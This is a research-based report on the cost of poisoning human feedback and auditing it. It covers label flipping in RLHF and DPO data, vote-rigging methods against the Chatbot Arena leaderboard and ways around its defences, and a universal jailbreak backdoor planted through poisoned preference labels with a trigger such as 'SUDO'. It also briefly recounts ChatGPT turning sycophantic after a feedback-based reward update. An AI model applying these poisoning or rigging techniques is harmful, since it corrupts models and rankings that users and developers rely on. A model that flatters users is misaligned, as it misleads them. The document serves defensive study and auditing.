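# The cost of poisoning human feedback and the cost of auditing it

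## How human feedback is collected, poisoned and audited

Human feedback is the record of what people thought of a model's answers. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic show people a language model's answers, record which ones they liked, and use that record to train the next version. Public ranking sites use the same kind of record to rank competing models. A feedback item is a single judgment, which can be a vote, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice between two answers, and n is the number of items collected.

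Anyone who can add feedback to the record can add dishonest feedback. A poisoned item is a feedback item that someone has supplied or altered to push the model or the ranking towards a goal of their own, and k is the number of poisoned items. The goal may be simply to raise one company's model in a ranking, or it may be to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. As n grows, the attacker's cost of adding k poisoned items may grow at a different rate from the defender's cost of finding them or making them harmless.

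### From a click to a trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early feedback. A worker typed a message to the model, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. Each pick produced a record of the prompt, the two replies and a preference label, which marks the reply the worker preferred. A label flip reverses that label without changing the replies.

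A choice between two answers does not reveal how good either of them is. The usual bridge from choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and ties the scores to the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability that A is chosen depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

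In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second neural network, called the reward model, learns to produce these scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built one for OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They replaced a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then trained the model on people's rankings of answers. The language model being trained then writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

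In Bradley-Terry training, the size of an item's gradient on the score gap equals one minus the probability that the reward model currently gives to the recorded choice. If the model already gives response A an 88% chance of being chosen, an honest label for A produces a gradient of 0.12, while a flipped label produces a gradient of 0.88 in the opposite direction, more than seven times as large. A single flipped label therefore moves the model more on a clear case than on a close one, although honest labels on similar prompts counteract it.

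Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can serve as the scores. The score of an answer y to a prompt x becomes

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the model in training, π_ref is its frozen starting version, and β sets how strongly training holds the two together. Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a training rule that makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest steps where the model currently has the order wrong. A DPO item therefore acts on the language model directly. In RLHF the click works at one remove, through a reward model that judges new answers which no annotator has seen.

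Each method is only part of a model's training. Developers also fine-tune on example answers and run reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and preference training mostly shapes style and hard-to-define qualities (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Public rankings use the same formula to score whole models, without using the votes for training. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a free website described by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor writes a prompt, the platform draws two models, and the visitor votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The site had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Rankings often show scores on the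 Elo scale from chess, a rescaled version of the Bradley-Terry scale in which one point of r corresponds to about 174 Elo points. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

With thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, users rate a single answer instead of comparing two. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) confirms that the company uses these ratings to shape its models. The statement followed an update that had introduced "an additional reward signal based on user feedback", as OpenAI put it in a passage quoted by Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. No attacker was involved, but the episode shows that ordinary users' ratings can affect a model deployed at full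 scale.

### Who gives the feedback, and what they control

Paid annotators are the most closely managed contributors. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, chose them by a screening test, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Customers wrote most of the prompts and models wrote the answers, which left the contractors to supply the labels. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can change only the labels, which they consider arguably the most realistic kind, and measure the cost of an attack as the number of labels flipped. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a label-flipper works on a fixed dataset and cannot create new comparisons. If 40 contractors share the work equally, one dishonest contractor can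 corrupt at most 2.5% of the labels.

Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so one dishonest ranking can add up to 36 false labels. But the developers averaged all pairs from one prompt into a single training example, so a ranking should be counted as closer to one item than to 36.

Crowdworkers take small tasks on open marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and Anthropic's interface had them write the prompts as well as label the answers. The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) is a worker in this position, who can put a trigger into the prompt and then prefer the worse answer, but cannot write the answers or label what the language model produces later, during reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr note that an obvious fix is to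 have one worker write the prompt and another judge the answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had not tried this, because one worker per item gave good results.

Ordinary users also write their own prompts and rate the answers. Nobody has interviewed them or signed a contract with them, and their feedback costs the developer almost nothing. They cannot choose which models appear on Arena, and in a chat product they can at most influence the answer through the prompt. Only someone with deeper access can fully control prompts, answers and labels together. For example, the supplier of a finished dataset can inject whole items.

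Bad feedback is far more common than hostile feedback. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from honest differences in taste. Such errors don't consistently favor one answer, which limits the harm. If people prefer A 80% of the time and a fifth of all labels are flipped at random, A's lead shrinks, but it still wins 68% of the recorded comparisons.

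Workers paid per task can earn more by clicking quickly without reading, and those who cheat this way have no interest in what the model learns. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage good work on a platform that pays by the hour, though the workers paid per task were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. They banned a small number of people for very poor work. Such cheats are fairly easy to catch because they do badly on everything, including gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in to test contributors.

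A targeted attacker wants to introduce particular errors, all in one direction, and has good reason to do the rest of the job well. An entrance test does little to stop such a person, who can pass by answering honestly. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, researchers required crowdworkers to judge at least nine of ten easy comparisons correctly, and hired 16 of the 50 who tried. Defences built for random mistakes also do little against this kind of attacker, which is why *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) treats random noise and adversarial flips as separate problems.

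### What each side pays for

The attacker has to pay for identities, actions and preparation. A contractor already on the payroll may need only one identity, but an outsider facing limits on each account needs many. In a Sybil attack, one person acts through many false identities. The actions are the k clicks and the honest work that covers for them. Preparation includes passing the vetting, learning how the developer uses the feedback, and working out which items are worth poisoning. It is largely a fixed cost, whereas the cost of actions rises with k.

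The defender's largest expense is usually people. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to recheck 160 Arena votes, with the models' names hidden and a search engine to verify facts, and each comparison took three to five minutes on average. Crowdworkers for *HREF* earned $16 an hour. At that wage a check costs between $0.80 and $1.33, and experts cost more. Lambert puts the cost of collecting a human preference item, as of 2026, at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, so checking an item costs about as much as collecting one.

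Repeated labelling means asking several people the same question. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested this against ordinary error and found that taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but required three times as many labels. A majority vote helps more than this against a lone attacker, because two honest labellers can outvote one liar, at least on comparisons where honest people agree.

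Computation is cheap by comparison. Lambert puts the cost of a judgment by a frontier model at under one cent, so checking a million items would cost less than $10,000. That estimate doesn't measure how much poisoning the model would detect.

Finally, a defender may discard honest feedback by mistake, a loss that is easy to overlook. Chiang and colleagues tried a statistical test for anomalous voters on 25 hand-picked abnormal users and 25 who looked normal. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one of the normal ones, and missed the other 12 abnormal users. The abnormal behavior was crude, such as sending "hi" a hundred times. A careful attacker would presumably be harder to catch, and a test loose enough to catch one would also flag more honest voters.

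### The random-audit rule

The simplest defence is a random audit: draw m items uniformly from the pile and have someone check each by hand. The chance that one drawn item is clean is 1 − k/n. The chance that all m are clean is about (1 − k/n)^m, so the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned item is about

1 − (1 − k/n)^m

To be 95% sure of drawing one, the defender needs (1 − k/n)^m to fall to 0.05. When k/n is small, that expression is close to e^(−mk/n), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. So mk/n must equal 3, which gives

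m ≈ 3n/k

A check detects a poisoned item only if the checker recognises it. If the checker recognises a drawn poisoned item with probability s, called the sensitivity, the rule becomes m ≈ 3n/(ks). A checker who recognises half of them therefore needs twice as many checks as one who recognises them all.

How m changes as the pile grows depends on k, the number of poisoned items the attacker needs. As n grows, k stays about the same in a fixed-count attack but rises in proportion to n in a fixed-share attack. The table compares 250 poisoned items with a poisoned share of 1%, assuming perfect sensitivity and three to five minutes per check.

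| Feedback items (n) | Checks if k = 250 | Hours of work | Checks if k is 1% of n | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12,000 | 600–1,000 | 300 | 15–25 |
| 10 million | 120,000 | 6,000–10,000 | 300 | 15–25 |
| 100 million | 1.2 million | 60,000–100,000 | 300 | 15–25 |

Against the fixed-share attack, one person can do the audit in half a week at any dataset size, while the number of items the attacker must poison, k, rises from 10,000 to a million. Against the fixed-count attack, the attacker needs 250 clicks at every dataset size, while the defender's labour rises a hundredfold, to between 30 and 50 people working for a year. These calculations cannot show which pattern real attacks follow. That requires experiments on datasets of different sizes.

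Even in the bad case, a fixed-count attack, the audit always covers the same fraction of the pile, because m/n = 3/k, which is 1.2% here. A developer who pays a dollar or more for each item has a data budget that grows with n, and could set aside one or two per cent of it for checks at every size. Thumbs ratings and votes from the public come with no such budget, and they are the kind of feedback most likely to reach a hundred million items.

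The defender does not know k, either. An audit has to look for the smallest attack that would do damage, and a clean result shows only that a larger attack is unlikely. Three hundred clean checks by a reliable checker support the conclusion that the poisoned share is below 1%, but give almost no evidence about whether 250 items in a million are poisoned.

A poisoned label can look exactly like an honest difference of opinion, which is the hardest part of the problem and isn't apparent from the sensitivity s alone. In the Arena recheck, experts agreed with the crowd's votes between 73% and 83% of the time, and with each other between 79% and 90%. Suppose a checker reviews 12,000 items drawn from a million, about three of them poisoned, and flags every label they disagree with. They would flag between 2,000 and 3,300 honest items. To pick out the three poisoned ones, a defender needs some further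 sign, such as a strange word in the prompt or a pattern in the contributor's history, but each extra sign they require lowers s and raises m.

### Removing the rest

The rule gives the number of items a developer must audit to find at least one poisoned item. An audit of 12,000 items with perfect sensitivity finds three on average and leaves 247 in the data. Finding them is still useful because the developer can halt the training run or reject the batch. Lambert describes vendors delivering feedback in weekly batches and buyers expecting to discard much of the early ones, so rejection is a familiar step. But on a small contract of about $500,000, rejecting one of six weekly batches would waste about $80,000 of data, nearly all of it unpoisoned.

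Removing poisoned items by reading alone takes much more work than finding one. To remove half of them, the defender has to read about half of the dataset. The attacker can exploit this by planting more items than the attack needs. If 250 items suffice, planting 500 takes the attacker only 250 extra clicks, but the defender then has to remove more than 250 to stop the attack, which takes about 500,000 checks in a dataset of a million items.

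If the record shows which account supplied each item, an auditor who finds one poisoned item can trace the others from the same account. How much this helps depends on how much feedback each account has given, which varies widely between datasets. Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations from 143 people in Anthropic's dataset, an average of nearly 2,400 each. In their own Arena data, 90,051 users had supplied 243,329 conversations, an average of fewer than three each.

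If one contributor supplies 250 poisoned conversations to a dataset like Anthropic's, finding the first still takes about 4,100 random checks, because knowing who supplied each conversation doesn't make a random check more likely to find a poisoned one. The developer can then find the rest by reading that contributor's 2,400 conversations, which takes 120 to 200 hours. Without contributor names, the developer would have to read all 338,704. The developer could instead delete all 2,400, but would lose about 2,100 honest conversations that would cost between $2,100 and $21,000 to replace at Lambert's prices.

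On Arena, the same discovery would expose few other poisoned votes, because at the average rate of voting, 250 of them would come from about 93 accounts. Each account the defender exposed would reveal only one or two more votes. To link the accounts, the defender would need other evidence, such as a shared internet address or an unlikely similarity in how they vote. The attacker would need about ninety extra accounts to get this protection.

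## Manipulating votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Almost anyone can vote on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors may submit as many prompts and votes as they like. A high rank brings a company publicity and customers, and outsiders can also have money at stake. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) lists a bet on the prediction market Polymarket that pays out based on which model ranks first on the leaderboard.

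Votes cast once the models' names are visible don't count towards the ranking, so an attacker who wants to raise a target model's rank must guess from the text whether it wrote either answer. Usually it wrote neither, because the platform picks the two models from a large pool. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), each public model typically has the same chance of appearing, though new and leading models get some extra appearances.

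### Recognising a model by its writing

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, measured how well an attacker can guess which model wrote an answer. The team came from Google and four universities and included several of Arena's developers. Asking a model for its name often works, but Arena discards votes on answers that contain a model's name, so the researchers also built detectors that rely on word choice.

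For each prompt, they collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from other models and counted how often each word appeared in each answer. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that turns such counts into a probability, here that an answer came from the target. They trained it on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. With the right kind of prompt, accuracy exceeded 95% for most of the 22 models. Prompts involving maths, coding or languages other than English separated the models best. Answer length alone gave an accuracy of between 63% and 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

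### How many votes it takes

Huang and colleagues then simulated the attack using 1,670,250 past votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker submitted a prompt, voted for the target if the detector recognised it, and otherwise left without voting. The researchers counted every prompt as an interaction, whether or not a vote followed, and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions.

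| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 1st down to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |

Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, less than 0.2% of the dataset. Casting those votes took 206,000 interactions, or 66 per vote. One would expect this ratio if models were drawn evenly, since each of the 129 models would appear in 2 out of 129 battles (Arena's term for comparisons), or about one in 65.

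A model's score is easier to manipulate when the model has few votes. The fifth-ranked model had 47,703 votes and the 129th-ranked model had 2,443, so each new vote shifted the lower-ranked model's score much more.

A better detector would save the attacker few votes. Lifting the bottom model 50 places took 1,246 votes with a perfect detector and 1,383 with one that was right 90% of the time. But these counts seem to leave out false alarms. The main simulation assumed a 5% false-alarm rate, which would produce about 10,000 mistaken votes over 206,000 interactions, three times the 3,127 votes reported. The extra votes would mostly go to other models at random, but they would give the platform more suspicious behaviour to notice.

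### The attacker's bill

Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

Here N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number one account can perform before a limit or a ban stops it. The attacker therefore needs N/m accounts, rounded up. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of an action, and the one-off cost of the detector. An action is a vote or an interaction, depending on what the defence restricts.

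The detector costs only about $440 to build. For each of 200 prompts, the attacker buys 50 answers of 512 tokens (word fragments) from each of about 30 models. Huang and colleagues priced the tokens at $5 per million for ten commercial models and $1.80 per million for twenty open ones, which comes to about $2.20 a prompt. On a site with no defences, the attacker needs only one account and clicks are almost free, so the detector is nearly the whole cost of the attack. Arena, however, has always had some protection, including bot detection.

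Requiring a login raises c_account from zero to the price of an email address, phone number or social media profile. Honest voters pay nothing extra because they already have one, though some may behave differently once they lose their anonymity. Arena was adding logins and CAPTCHAs when the study came out, and it now invites visitors to sign up or log in on its home page. Logins raise the attacker's costs only if Arena doesn't count votes from visitors who haven't logged in.

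Rate limits lower m. Suppose each account may make 100 interactions and costs $0.26 (see *What false accounts and AI-generated respondents cost*). Moving from fifth to first place then takes 206,000 / 100 = 2,060 accounts, which cost about $536. With the detector, the attack still costs less than $1,000. The table compares this with other defences against the same attack, using an illustrative CAPTCHA price.

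| Defence | What the attacker must buy | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 interactions per account | 2,060 accounts | $536 |
| 10 interactions per account | 20,600 accounts | $5,356 |
| 100 votes per account, unlimited prompts | 32 accounts | $8 |
| A CAPTCHA at every prompt, at $0.001 each | 206,000 solutions | $206 |
| A new prompt for every interaction | 206,000 prompts and detectors | $453,200 |
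| A new prompt after every vote | 3,127 prompts and detectors | $6,879 |

The account figures are based on the assumptions that automated clicking is free, that no account is banned early, and that the limit never resets. If the limit reset every day, 100 accounts costing $26 in total could complete the attack in 21 days. Limiting only votes would be almost useless, because the attacker spends most of the time on battles where the target doesn't appear.

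Huang and colleagues suggest setting the vote limit near the activity of a typical honest user. Users in their dataset cast 3.5 votes each on average, so a limit of ten would not affect most of them but would restrict the most active. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the longest session contained 118 votes.

CAPTCHAs, short puzzles meant to tell people from software, raise c_action because commercial services charge to solve them. Honest visitors have to solve them too, and a puzzle at every prompt would annoy people who only came to chat.

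The largest figure in the table, about $453,000, is the attacker's cost when the leaderboard doesn't count votes on prompts that someone has already used. Each detector works for only one prompt, so each new prompt costs the attacker another $2.20. But if a prompt counts as used only after a vote, the attacker can repeat it until the target model appears, and the total cost falls to about $6,900.

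Even the lower figure assumes that every new prompt needs its own detector. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a single classifier to tell 25 models apart on any prompt. It identified the right model about 79% of the time on prompts outside its training data. With answers from three models on the real site, it was right for 161 of 180 such prompts. Training it took 4,000 answers from each model and a few hours on two graphics processors. Those 100,000 answers would cost about $256 at the highest token price and the answer length that Huang and colleagues assumed. Covering 300 models instead of 25 would raise that to about $3,000, still far below $453,000, though accuracy might fall with so many models to tell apart.

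A company promoting its own model can avoid even this expense. It can log everything the model writes and search the log for each answer, or give the model a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words. Both methods still work when new prompts are required.

If bot detection worked perfectly, the attacker would have to pay people to do the clicking. At one minute per interaction and $16 an hour, the wage of the *HREF* crowdworkers, 206,000 interactions would cost about $55,000. Huang and colleagues accept that no defence can stop an attacker who can afford to hire many real users, and they aim instead to make the attack expensive.

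### Looking for suspicious voters

Checking individual votes by hand would not help much. By the random-audit rule, about 1,600 checks would probably include one of the 3,127 rigged votes, but the checker would see only that somebody preferred one plausible answer to another. An account's full voting record contains more evidence. If the platform can use that evidence to ban accounts before they reach their limit, it lowers m further.

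Huang and colleagues propose a test that uses ordinary users' votes to calculate how improbable an account's voting record would be for such a user. It flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary users have a record at least as improbable. Applied to all 477,322 users in the dataset, that threshold would also flag roughly 4,800 honest ones. The test could catch an attacker who voted at random in battles without the target model, but an attacker who voted for the higher-ranked model in those battles easily escaped it.

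Their defense is to publish a slightly false ranking. The platform adds random noise to the scores it displays, keeps the true scores private, and looks for accounts whose votes fit the false scores better than the true ones. More noise exposes more attackers, but it also puts more models in the wrong order on the public leaderboard.

A false ranking is also hard to combine with open data, because an attacker who had all the votes could calculate the true scores. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced by a newer one, promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025 so that others could reproduce it. Arena now releases a fraction of its data, and still presents this as a way for anyone to audit the leaderboard.

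Min and colleagues tested three defences and found ways around each of them. One suspends a user who makes the same choice many times in a row. Against an attacker who always abstained when the target was absent, it removed 80% of the gain in rank, even with a limit of 100 repetitions, but an attacker who chose at random would get past it. They also tried Huang and colleagues' test of voting records, this time against a stronger attack. When the attacker cast about 20% of their votes honestly, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

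The last defence deletes surprising votes, regardless of who cast them. At the strictest setting, it discards any vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning based on past results. The stronger attack still gained six or seven places. The filter could also do a lot of damage to honest data. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter would delete the other 25% of votes and make the stronger model look unbeatable.

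These defences require hardly any labour from the platform, however many votes it receives. Their main drawbacks are that they discard some honest accounts and votes and inconvenience legitimate visitors.

### Votes on other models

The attack in Huang and colleagues' simulation wastes about 98% of its interactions because the target model is absent from them. Min and colleagues found that votes between two other models can still change the target's rank, because the Bradley-Terry method fits all the scores together.

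Suppose the target model ranks just below a rival, and the rival's score depends partly on its wins against model X. If the attacker votes for model Y in a battle between X and Y, X looks weaker. The rival's wins over X then count for less, and its score drops slightly. One such vote has a tiny effect, but the attacker can cast one in almost every battle.

To measure the gain, Min and colleagues added rigged votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones. The table shows how many places six models gained on average, from an average starting rank of about 92nd out of 129. The vote counts here include battles in which the attacker abstains, so they correspond to what the earlier study calls interactions.

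| Interactions | Voting only when the target appears | Voting in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 place | 5 places |
| 20,000 | 5 places | 10 places |
| 50,000 | 13 places | 22 places |

Raising a model five places took 20,000 interactions with the simpler attack and 5,000 with the broader one. The broader attack therefore cuts N in the cost formula, and the number of accounts, by three quarters. For larger gains, the reduction is closer to half. Sampling the target model less often doesn't protect the ranking either, because models still rose five places with 20,000 interactions when the target never appeared.

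The attacker in this table knows every model's name, which makes the gains optimistic. When names were unavailable in half the battles, the gain from 20,000 interactions fell from ten places to between four and six. Honest votes arriving at the same time made little difference. In one test, Min and colleagues added 100,000 honest votes, five times the number of rigged votes, and the most effective attack still gained ten places.

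Most of these models were in the lower part of the ranking, where a small change in score can move a model past several others. The table is therefore a poor guide to what it would take to reach first place.

### How the bill grows with the number of votes

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how the attack scales, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 rigged votes, under 2% of the total, moved some models up two or three places. With up to 10,000 rigged votes, 23 of the 55 models rose more than ten places, and the largest gain was 20. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had taken part in more battles.

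In their scaling experiment, they varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size and rigged about 10% of the votes each time. For sizes above 100,000 votes, they drew the extra votes from the existing ones. The largest gain in rank stayed about the same at every size, with no statistically significant trend. This is therefore a fixed-share attack, in which an attacker needs about twice as many rigged votes for the same gain when the total doubles.

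An eightfold range is narrow, and the larger datasets contained no new opinions. But the result also follows from how the scores are fitted. If every vote, honest or rigged, is counted twice, the scores that make the votes most probable stay the same. So as long as new honest votes resemble the old ones, the number of rigged votes an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of honest votes.

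Adding more models doesn't much change the number of interactions needed by an attacker who votes only on the target. If the number of models doubles while the total number of votes stays the same, each model has half as many votes, so the attacker needs about half as many rigged votes. But the target also appears half as often, so the number of interactions stays roughly constant.

According to Fleisig and colleagues, Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, about three times as many as in the earlier simulations. If the number of interactions needed grows in proportion, moving from fifth to first would take about 617,000. At 100 interactions per account and $0.26 per account, the accounts would cost about $1,600. The cost rises with the size of the leaderboard, but it starts so low that size gives little protection.

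An attacker targeting a newly listed model may not need more rigged votes as the whole leaderboard grows. Arena lists a model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. The model's position depends mainly on those votes and little on the millions cast on older models. The number of rigged votes needed at that point should therefore depend on the new model's own votes, which makes the attack closer to a fixed-count one. Arena also shows new models more often, so the attacker wastes fewer interactions. As honest votes on the new model accumulate, they dilute the rigged ones, and the attacker has to keep adding more to hold the position. Fleisig and colleagues changed the size of the whole dataset at once, so their experiment doesn't cover this case.

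The required share also depends on how close the neighbouring scores are. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched for the votes with the most influence on the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. In a smaller set of 10,501 votes on web development, they could not change the leader even by adding votes equal to 5% of the total. The gap between the top models mattered more there than the number of votes.

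An outsider could not easily reproduce the nine-vote attack on Arena, because the platform chooses which models each voter compares. The larger dataset has 64 models, which make 2,016 possible pairs, so if pairs were drawn evenly, a particular pair would come up about once in 2,000 prompts. Reversing votes that are already recorded requires access to the database. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that rankings are similarly fragile when votes are deleted, including on leaderboards for vision, web design and search.

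Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter standard, under which one model overtakes another only if its whole confidence interval, the range of scores consistent with the votes, lies above the other's. This raised the number of changes needed about 13-fold on average. A platform could apply this standard at no extra cost by showing close models as tied, although companies and gamblers would probably still look for a single winner.

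### Honest votes on selected prompts

Fleisig and colleagues describe another way to raise a model's rank, in which the attacker writes prompts in an area where the model is unusually strong and then votes honestly. This requires no false votes and no guessing which model wrote an answer. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th when the researchers added battles in Hungarian. Some models changed rank after as few as 500 extra battles, and the largest gain with up to 10,000 was 15 places.

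A test for dishonest voting can't detect this attack, since another honest user would have voted the same way. The platform could group similar prompts and give each group a fixed weight, so that many Hungarian prompts would count no more than a few. But the attacker can choose less obvious groups. When Fleisig and colleagues sorted prompts by features such as creativity and domain knowledge instead of language, models still gained up to 14 places. They also propose a scoring method that gives clusters of similar prompts diminishing influence, but it is only theoretical, and calculating all the similarities may take a lot of computation.

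Companies can also distort the ranking by submitting models. A company can help one model gain on its rivals by adding copies of another model that loses to it but beats those rivals. Ten copies raised one model from 19th place to 4th. Giving more weight to wins by strong models reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. A simpler defense would be to limit how many similar models a company may submit.

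Fleisig and colleagues recommend countering false votes with verified logins, a search for accounts whose votes keep helping the same model, and a rule against viewing many battles without voting. The last measure might add little to an attacker's work. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, moving a model from fifth to first took 206,000 interactions when the attacker abstained from battles without the target, and between 192,000 and 196,000 when they voted in those battles too. Compulsory voting would give the platform more votes to examine, but it would also push attackers towards the more efficient method that Min and colleagues found. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that a group would remain hard to detect if it shared out the rigged votes or mixed them with honest ones.

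### Evidence of real attacks

All of these attacks were simulated on stored votes. Fleisig and colleagues did not manipulate the live rankings, for ethical reasons. In their main results, they assumed that the attacker can identify the models. Their methods for identifying models work on ordinary prompts. For most open-weight models, these methods were right more than 80% of the time on the answers where they were most confident, but for three OpenAI models they were right only about 40–50% of the time.

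In January 2025, Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. A Reddit post, since removed, described a vote attack, but the claim is unconfirmed and it is unclear whether the target was Arena. In the discussion, the pseudonymous writer gwern pointed out that the operators had replied only that an attacker "may not notice" their votes being filtered, not that they had blocked this attack. Silent filtering can make an attacker keep paying for votes that no longer count, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the defences work.

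## Annotators who plant a backdoor in preference data

False preference labels can change how a model behaves, because developers train on them, whereas false votes on Arena only change a model's position in a ranking. In November 2023 Rando and Tramèr, two researchers at ETH Zurich, showed that an annotator could use such labels to build a universal jailbreak into a model. Anyone who adds a secret word to a harmful request can then get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

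Most later work on poisoned preference data builds on this experiment. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) calls it the first poisoning attack on RLHF, but *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a slightly earlier demonstration, in which a trigger word raised the reward for answers with positive sentiment. The earlier attack had a much narrower target than a model's whole safety training.

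### Corrupting the reward model

The attacker writes a harmful request, ends it with a trigger such as "SUDO", and marks the more harmful of the two replies as the better one. Honest annotators also write harmful requests, because this part of the data is meant to teach the model to refuse them, so a search for harmful prompts would find mostly the work of honest annotators.

Collecting new feedback would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on the 42,537 comparisons in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset. They picked a share of these at random, added the trigger to each prompt and flipped the label. They then trained reward models from the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2.

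The table shows the smaller reward model's accuracy on about 2,200 test comparisons. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gave the safe answer the higher score.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned labels | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
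| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With only 212 poisoned labels, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in more than half of the pairs that contained the trigger. With 5% of the labels poisoned, its accuracy fell from 73% to about 27%. It had already reversed nearly all its judgments, so doubling the poisoned share to 10% had little further effect.

Without the trigger, accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tested the reward model in the usual way would see nothing wrong. Results were similar for the larger model and for six other triggers, one of which was a single character.

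### Why reinforcement learning resists

A corrupted reward model does not harm users until a language model is trained with it. Rando and Tramèr therefore also ran the reinforcement learning stage, using the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). They gave each finished model 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared only once they had poisoned 5% of the comparisons, ten times the share that had seriously damaged the reward model, and it was stronger at 10%. The size of the language model made no clear difference.

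The main obstacle is that the language model now writes its own answers, which the attacker can neither write nor label. Training can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model produces one, and a model that starts from safe examples seldom does. The attacker's prompts are also outnumbered. At a poisoned share of 0.5%, one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and the other 199 train the model to answer safely. Rando and Tramèr suspect that noise plays a part too, because honest annotators disagree so often that RLHF has to tolerate many wrong labels anyway.

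Some changes lowered the poisoning rate the attack needed. With two passes of reinforcement learning instead of one, the attack succeeded at 3%, though less strongly than at 5% with a single pass. The number of triggered prompts the model saw can't fully explain this difference, because two passes at 3% include more of them than one pass at 5%. The reward model's bias was also weaker at 3%. An attack limited to prompts about murder succeeded at 3% too, but it had little effect on other topics.

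The 5% figure may be too low for an attacker who can corrupt only the reward model. The main experiment also used the poisoned comparisons in the initial fine-tuning, where the language model learned to imitate the preferred answers. Rando and Tramèr say they did this for simplicity and that the attack works without it.

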